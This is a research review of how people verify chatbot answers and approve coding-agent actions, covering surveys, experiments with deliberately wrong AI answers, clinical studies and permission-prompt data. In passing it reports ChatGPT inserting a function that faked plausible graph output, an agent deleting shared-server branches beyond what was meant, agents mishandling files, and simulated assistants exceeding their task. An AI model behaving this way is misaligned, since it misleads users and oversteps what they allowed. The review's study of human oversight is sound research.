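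Habit may matter more than people's own explanations suggest. Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment that recorded the pages people opened, and the biggest influence on checking was the participant's own tendency to verify, whatever the question. Among the other factors, existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor, and people with high trust tended not to consult outside sources. Knowing more about chatbots seemed to affect how people judged information rather than whether they checked it. These results don't refute the surveys, because all the questions in the experiment were trivia with similar stakes. They do suggest that when little depends on an answer, some people check anyway and others hardly ever do.

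### Waiting for an answer to look wrong

People also commonly check answers that seem odd. In Kelley and colleagues' study, 11% of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Several of Ryser and colleagues' participants similarly relied on gut feeling. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a quick filter, especially when people can't verify an answer, but acknowledge that it can create false confidence. Kelley and colleagues are more worried, because people who check only when a result looks suspicious may never check answers with subtle errors.

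In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated wrong chatbot answers almost as accurate as correct ones. In June 2025, 5,151 American AI users each spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong plant advice was to water it every day and put it in direct sunlight, and the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass to get the acceleration, instead of dividing. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), participants gave correct answers an average of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

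A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests that about one in eight people who saw a wrong answer rated it below the midpoint, compared with about one in 15 who saw a correct one. If people checked only the answers they rated below the midpoint, they would check wrong answers nearly twice as often as correct ones but still leave almost nine in ten wrong answers unchecked. The participants were judging a stranger's conversation, and many had probably never owned a snake plant. People may notice more errors when the question is their own and they intend to use the answer.

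Users can also miss an error because the output looks like what they hoped to see. One of the students interviewed by Viana and colleagues used ChatGPT to write code for statistical analysis and got a working graph, but then the graph stopped changing, whatever data went in. ChatGPT had added a function that generated the output the student would probably want. The student had accepted the function without noticing, and the graph would have kept looking right if the data had never changed.

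Doubting a chatbot's answer is more useful when people already know the subject, but they tend to know least about it when they most need an answer. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 academic researchers, who checked some details in summaries of papers they already knew but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. One admitted accepting information outside their expertise if it sounded plausible. Familiar names could also reassure people too easily. When a chatbot suggested a concept that one researcher recognised, the researcher adopted it without checking further.

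More generally, people seem to check summaries less carefully. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying uncritically on AI-written summaries. Checking a summary properly means reading much of the original, which people use summaries to avoid.

### What researchers said and what they did

Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched researchers work and then interviewed them, which let the team compare the participants' principles with their behaviour. They told participants that the study was about information-seeking and did not mention verification until the interview, so participants had less reason to check for the observers' benefit than they would in a survey or experiment about checking. Participants also chose tasks they had already planned to do with a chatbot.

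Nine of the 16 said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Several called verification essential to academic work. One warned against taking information at face value on an unfamiliar topic, then accepted a method they had never heard of as useful without looking it up. Another suspected that a quotation was invented, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and was reassured. The same researcher did not check the quotation before it or the two after it. A successful check of one quotation is only weak evidence that the next is accurate, especially when the tool had given this researcher inaccurate quotations before.

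Six researchers noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. In one case, the chatbot named a slightly different version of an AI model than the paper did, and the researcher decided that the difference did not matter for the task. The same researcher went back to the source on a question about the dataset, which did matter. Better error detection would not have changed the outcome where researchers accepted an error, because they had already noticed it and decided not to correct it.

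The checks had mixed success. Searching a paper for a chatbot's exact words failed when the chatbot had paraphrased. Some links led to missing or wrong pages. One researcher asked a chatbot whether a paper included a particular term and got what they needed. Another asked why it had called something a deductive inference, found the reply no clearer and turned to a paper they already knew. For a third, checking a second source introduced an error. They distrusted a chatbot's description of a paper but believed the linked research website, which wrongly labelled it a systematic review, and they discarded the paper because they wanted other kinds of study.

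Visani Scozzi and colleagues also count it as a failure when a researcher searched Google Scholar for a reference and could not find it because it was fabricated. The search still caught the error, so it would be more accurate to say that the checks often exposed bad references but often failed to provide good ones.

The study is small, and it could not follow the researchers until they wrote their papers, when they may have done some of the checks they had postponed. Most of the researchers could truthfully have said in a survey that they sometimes verify what chatbots write. That answer would cover both the quotation that one researcher traced to its source and the two that followed.

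### What conversation logs can show

Conversation logs cover far more people than direct observation can. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot website. For each conversation, a Claude model recorded only whether each of 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal or checking facts, was present. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app.

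Users gave more direction in these conversations. The share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations, and the share who specified a format was 14.5 points higher. But users were less likely to evaluate the result. The share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower, and the share who asked Claude to explain its reasoning was 3.1 points lower.

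Anthropic suggests that users may question a polished product less because it looks finished. It also suggests that facts may matter less in designing an app than in a legal analysis, and that users may check artifacts outside the conversation, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to ask for refinements when Claude had produced an artifact, which gives the last explanation some support, since many had evidently looked at the artifact and wanted something changed. Users can check whether an app works by trying it out, but that kind of check would not reveal a false claim in a report, and the published comparison groups apps and reports together.

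The index therefore gives a reason to suspect that people question finished-looking work less, but it does not establish this. The difference is also correlational, and the conversations compared were about different tasks. An experiment could test this by giving people the same content as plain chat text and as a formatted document, and recording which they checked.

The logs are even less suited to measuring how often people check in general. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out everyone who read one answer and left. Someone who used a search engine in another window, or silently compared the answer with what they knew, would count as not having checked. The logs can also overcount checking, because asking Claude for its reasoning counts as evaluation even if the user accepts whatever explanation it gives.

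Anthropic also found that users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, and it advises people to stay in the conversation. The advice may be good, but longer conversations also give people more chances to question Claude's reasoning, so part of the association could arise even if refining an answer doesn't make people more critical.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

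In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, studied which personal and task characteristics are associated with more scrutiny. They surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically, yes or no, and rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI and in their ability to evaluate the result.

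*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) summarises the finding that people reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output. General trust in AI was not a significant predictor.

The survey can't establish that confidence in AI makes people careless. People who seldom check may instead stay confident because they find few errors. People may also be confident because the task is easy for the AI, in which case it is reasonable to scrutinize the output less. The result would be concerning if people's confidence exceeded the AI's accuracy, but Lee and colleagues did not test the accuracy of the outputs.

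Critical thinking is also broader than checking for factual errors. The researchers explained the term with examples that included verifying the accuracy of code and checking the tone of an email. The examples probably helped people remember what they had done, but may also have encouraged them to count a quick read for tone as critical thinking.

The finding about general trust seems to conflict with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which trust predicted less checking. One possible explanation is that Lee and colleagues measured both trust and confidence in the AI for the particular task. If trusting people check less mainly because they expect the AI to do that task well, the confidence measure would account for most of the effect. Telling people to be sceptical of AI in general may therefore achieve less than telling them which tasks it does badly.

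### Reminders, confidence labels and sources

The simplest way for chatbots to prompt people to check is a reminder on the screen. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents several messages and had them highlight words they liked or disliked. "Verify the results" got about four favourable responses for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5. Kelley and colleagues recommend clear advice on how to check and fewer vague, repeated warnings, at least for regular users, who mostly know that AI makes mistakes.

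The exercise measured what people like to read, but a warning that annoys people could still make them check, and a pleasant reminder could have no effect after the first week. Some respondents also wanted to know how to double-check, which a short reminder doesn't tell them. Even a tool made for double-checking may go unused. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, no Gemini user tried its double-check feature, though only two of the 16 participating researchers appear to have used Gemini.

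Another approach is to show how confident the system is. In their experiment with screenshots, Warren and colleagues added confidence labels, percentages, source icons or cautious wording to some answers. People rated answers with a high-confidence indicator as slightly more accurate than those with a low-confidence one (3.77 compared with 3.62). The difference in ratings between correct and wrong answers was about as large, and the indicator shifted ratings by a similar amount whether the answer was right or wrong. A confidence label can therefore help only if it is accurate. The differences between types of indicator were small, and their effects on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

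The experiment recorded ratings and intentions, and participants couldn't click through to a source in the screenshot, so it can't show whether a low-confidence label would have led them to look anything up. Interviews with eight young chatbot users suggest that a label could either encourage or discourage checking. One thought a label would help them decide how much research to do. Another took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

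Warren and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that measured behaviour. In one, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones, so some of the benefit came from a general reluctance to accept answers. In another, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" changed how much people relied on an answer, and the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. Relying less on an answer is different from checking it, because a person can discard an answer without finding out whether it was true.

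People can check an AI's answer against its sources, but it is difficult to get them to open those sources. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people who verified the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much at times. The students observed by Ouyang and Narechania rarely clicked on references and were generally satisfied with the answers anyway, even from a chatbot whose references were less accurate. A link alone may reassure people. One interviewee said that links made it seem as if the AI had actually done research.

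Reducing the effort of checking looks more promising. According to Warren and colleagues, people judging whether claims were true used evidence more when it was built into the page, for example behind a drop-down button, than when it was on another website. The people they interviewed also preferred short excerpts placed next to the claim. These excerpts have to come directly from the source, because if the model writes them, the user is only comparing one AI output with another.

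## Experiments in which the AI gives a wrong answer

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's answers know which answers are wrong, so they can count how many of the errors participants accept. Surveys and conversation logs seldom show which answers were wrong. If some participants work without AI, comparing the two groups also shows how many of the same mistakes people would have made anyway.

### Reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer

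Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments of this kind, in which 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at individual problems. They used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) gives the best-known example, which asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat is $1.00 dearer.

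The tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem is that the ball costs 10 cents. Two small sums are enough to show that this is wrong, without any outside source. The bat costs $1 more than the ball, so it would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10. Shaw and Nave used reworded problems because many people already know the originals.

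A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared alongside the problems. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, selected at random, with a short explanation each time. About half of its answers were wrong.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the problems right. Another 238 people could use it. They got 71.0% right on problems where the chatbot was instructed to answer correctly and 31.5% right where it was instructed to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the problems.

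Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and gave the correct one 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer the remaining 7.1% of the time. These figures exclude problems where the participant never opened the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some of those who adopted it would have made the same mistake alone. In the first experiment, the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although participants opened it on only 52.8% of the problems where it was faulty. If it had no effect when left closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when opened. Participants adopted its wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where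 they opened it. By this rough calculation, they would otherwise have been right in about a third of the cases where they adopted the wrong answer, and would probably have made an error anyway in the rest.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their average confidence rating was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without access, and receiving more wrong answers did not detectably lower it. Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and adopted more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test adopted fewer.

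### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often participants adopted the chatbot's answers after consulting it.

| Experiment and condition | Correct answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted |
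|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Participants were better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones when they received both payment and feedback. They then adopted correct answers about 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with at most 13 points without payment and feedback. The gap grew because they rejected many more wrong answers without becoming more suspicious of correct ones, but they still adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

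Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The combination also improved people's own reasoning. On the one problem each participant had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with payment and feedback and 42.4% without. A twenty-cent payment wouldn't have taught participants arithmetic, so many of them could probably have scrutinized the answers more than they did at first.

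### Failing to check and missing the error

Someone who adopts a wrong answer may or may not have checked it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, finding the error and acting on the result. They reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, while few measured doubt or verification directly. Shaw and Nave also did not record whether participants in their experiments did the sum.

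In most cases, people probably accepted wrong answers to the reasoning problems because they didn't check them. Putting an answer back into the problem is an easy check, and people overruled the chatbot about twice as often when they received payment and feedback. But some participants may have checked by solving the problem from the beginning. That is a poor check here because intuition can lead them to the same wrong answer, which then seems to confirm the chatbot's.

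In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people could check the answers from memory, and the researchers chose a model that almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer, which is sensible when they can neither remember a detail nor verify it.

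In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Participants in that experiment who would gain 10 cents for each correct answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one consulted the AI slightly less and got 17% right, but still declined only 2% of the questions. When the AI's advice appeared without people asking for it and no money was at stake, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

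The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. Some may have suspected an error and left it alone, and others may have looked less carefully because finding one would mean more work.

Recordings of people working can help separate these possibilities. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who inserted plausible false information into a chatbot's responses while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The people who relied on the chatbot most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading. They also accepted false information after visibly hesitating over it. Those who hesitated already had some doubt but did not act on it, so better detection would not have been enough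 for them.

### Doctors who receive faulty advice

Professionals know more than the participants in most experiments and have more practice at judging evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual diagnostic resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. The control group received recommendations without errors.

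Doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the control group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the control group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors with faulty advice still got about 62% of the other three right. This is much better than in the reasoning experiments, but some doctors never saw the errors because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

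*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

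Experience also seemed to help in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiologists in training. The trainees chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when a language model's risk estimate was sound and 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Early-stage trainees accounted for much of the decline in diagnostic accuracy, while advanced trainees' performance was stable. More experienced doctors may check more often, or they may be better at recognising an error when they look.

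All of these experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each difference comes from losing useful help. A comparison group working without AI is needed to measure the harm from the errors alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI advice improved performance overall but about 7% of the time caused errors that people would probably not have made alone. It did not find that time pressure made such errors more frequent, though there may have been too few of them to tell.

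Feedback helped people with the reasoning problems, but it did not help the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each outcome right after their decision.

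Participants gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the true value was 50 for both. Following the labels made the labels look accurate, because more of the first group received the drug and so more of them recovered. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and about 14 among the 30 others. To discover the mistake, the doctor would have to compare only the treated patients in each group. Feedback probably worked better on the reasoning problems because an "incorrect" message after a problem requires no such comparison.

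### Whether relying on AI weakens the skill a check needs

Many checks depend on the person's own knowledge, and people may lose that knowledge if an AI does the work for them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people in an online MIT Media Lab study, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without its help. Unlike the chatbots in the other experiments, this one was reliable, because the researchers had already removed the items it misclassified.

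Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when participants judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, which participants increasingly judged to be real. They did not get better at recognising real items, so a growing tendency to call everything real probably does not explain the whole decline.

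The 15-point fall is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. Both measurements came right after participants had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the fall as a comparison with performance "before the study started". When participants judged items at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or fatigue within a session explains at least part of the larger fall.

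The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Participants might have become bored with judging headlines by the third session even without a chatbot. In addition, 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out before the end. The result is consistent with the idea that relying on AI weakens judgement, but can't establish that it does.

Rani and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. The study took place in real clinics but was observational, so another change over the same period may explain the decline. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable concern, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. It would lower the detection rate even if people checked as often as before. It should matter most for checks that rely on judgement, such as reading a scan, and much less for looking up a court case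 in a database.

The way an AI helps may matter too. In the MIT study, participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions were somewhat better at later spotting fake items without help (correlation 0.29). This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it should be tested in a future experiment before it is used to justify redesigning chatbots.

### How laboratory conditions bias the results

People probably check less in experiments with small stakes than they would at work, so these experiments probably exaggerate how many errors get through. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on excessive reliance on automated advice. Several of the experiments that found excessive reliance had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent in seven experiments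 where specialists did tasks that matched their real work. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment also did better with payment and feedback, which suggests that stakes matter. Still, some lawyers have filed invented cases despite having both expertise and a stake in the outcome.

Participants also have no client or patient who depends on them. Such a duty should encourage checking, so its absence probably exaggerates the errors too. But participants work alone, so they can't skip checking on the assumption that a colleague will review the answer later, as people in organisations often do. This could make the laboratory results too favourable.

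The effect of unusually frequent errors is harder to predict. They may make people more suspicious, so people may catch a larger share of them than in ordinary use, but that depends on whether they find out about the errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody told participants which answers were wrong. In the third, participants who received feedback and relied on the chatbot would soon have learned that it was often mistaken. Someone whose chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers would learn of an error much less often, so feedback would probably help less outside the laboratory.

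Experiments in which the AI is often wrong also make using it look like a worse choice than it usually is. Participants in the first experiment got 71.0% of problems right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average of about 51% was still better than the 45.8% of people without the chatbot. If they had used it the same way at other error rates, it would have lowered their average accuracy only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the problems. Accepting answers without checking can therefore improve a person's results on average while letting most of the AI's errors through.

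Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids. When an answer needs a source, this rule prevents checks that people might otherwise make and so inflates the number of errors. The rule probably mattered little for problems that require only arithmetic. The doctors in Pakistan could use their normal resources and were still misled, so access to sources does not always prevent errors.

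Researchers also tend to choose especially tempting wrong answers, which are harder to catch than the average mistake made by models of the time. But current models rarely fail at problems like the bat and ball, and their remaining errors tend to be in harder material, where checking an answer takes more than simple arithmetic. People may catch those errors even less often than they caught the wrong answers in these experiments.

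## Approving an agent's actions, and how checking changes with volume and trust

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody uses it, but when an agent deletes a folder or sends a file, the effect is immediate. The user therefore has to check the action beforehand, and permission prompts make this possible by asking for approval.

Coding agents can ask for approval very often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program). Users could reduce the number of prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing standing rules for certain commands, or switching to a mode that bypasses all prompts.

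Judging a permission prompt is harder in some ways than reviewing code. The action hasn't happened yet, so the user has to predict what it will do, and the prompt may not contain enough information to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and even a user who reads the whole prompt has almost no chance of spotting the danger.

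### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

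Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so their review would have added little to the automated check.

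The sample is large enough that the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The study's design is a bigger source of doubt, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the machine. Some may have recognised the command as destructive but approved it because a test environment contains nothing worth protecting, and the study would count them as having missed the danger. Paid testers may also care more about finishing the session than about somebody else's files.

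Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Real mistakes often look more reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent asked to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of development in a project). The agent tried to delete matching branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Developers probably stop more than 13.6% of blatantly dangerous commands in their own projects, but they could easily stop a smaller share of commands like this one.

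Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a low figure for human review. An independent replication would therefore be useful, particularly one in which people work on their own code. The conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing the study, though, because the design is simple and most of the dangerous commands would go through even if people stopped three times the reported share.

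The objection about the test environment applies less to the fall from 17% to 5%, because the environment was the same throughout the session. But unless the position of the dangerous prompt was random, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. People who approve prompts without reading them get through 50 faster, so part of the decline could be due to who reached the later prompts rather than to each person's attention fading.

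### Why other experiments find more careful reviewers

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each of which needed their approval. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers, divided among four prompt designs, each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

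| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The gap is most likely due to how often the reviewers saw a bad request. People who have just refused one watch for the next, whereas Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless commands before the only dangerous one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, cites research showing that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's study is the most realistic of the three in this respect.

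Yan also described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money, which made it much easier to judge than a shell command. Whether an action was bad was partly a matter of taste. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, and many of them may have liked the idea.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of adding information to the approval prompt. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request itself. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt. The share fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and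 a log of the agent's steps, and to 24.2% when the display linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. Both fuller displays did much better than the ordinary prompt, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

The improvement came with slower decisions. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the linked display. Participants also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (103 of 120 with the linked display, compared with 110). At 500 requests a day, the linked display's extra 17 seconds per request would add up to more than two hours.

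### What users do with prompts in everyday work

Claude Code users approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The approval rate by itself cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. A plan usually comes once, before the work begins, and describes a whole approach, so reading it can save hours of work in the wrong direction. Reading one more routine command usually saves nothing. Users could therefore be choosing sensibly where to focus their attention, even if they hardly look at the prompts.

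The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still see, so it makes review look more common than it is. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any command that runs Python, which approves nearly everything in advance because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

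Bypassing permission prompts is not always careless, because some developers confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated or controlled environment.

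Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said close review defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Among respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Anthropic's experiment casts some doubt on this selective approach, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that should have attracted a closer look. Users must notice that a request is risky before they can give it extra attention, and those who click by habit may not read far enough to notice.

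### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), examined how supervision varies with experience, using Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

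Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. On this reading, new users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users check fewer individual actions, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. They may also be better at judging when to step in.

The less favourable reading is that people simply review less, and the rise in interruptions does not rule this out. A user who sees prompts can object to an action by refusing it, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt. The interruption rate could rise as people switch to auto-approve, even if they object no more often than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more human input. If their turns are also longer, each turn offers more opportunities to interrupt, so interruptions per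 action could be flat or falling.

Interruptions are still uncommon, at 9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the finding as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

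Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they had grown used to leaving it alone.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that people who use an agent heavily may have been keen on automation from the start. Someone who signed up after 19 September must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. Following the same users over time would show how much each person changes.

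An experiment could separate the two readings by planting wrong but harmless actions in auto-approved sessions and measuring the share that users stop before the actions take effect. If experienced users direct their attention better, they should stop at least as large a share as new users do, and their interruptions should cluster on faulty turns. Timing would also matter, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database shows that the user was watching but doesn't prevent the loss.

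The available evidence leans towards less review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of experience more directly. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the project's visible checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results. Those who were better at Python fixed more, but experience with agent tools made no detectable difference. The study was small and concerned code rather than commands, but it does not support the idea that using agents a lot teaches people where to look.

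### When a check pays

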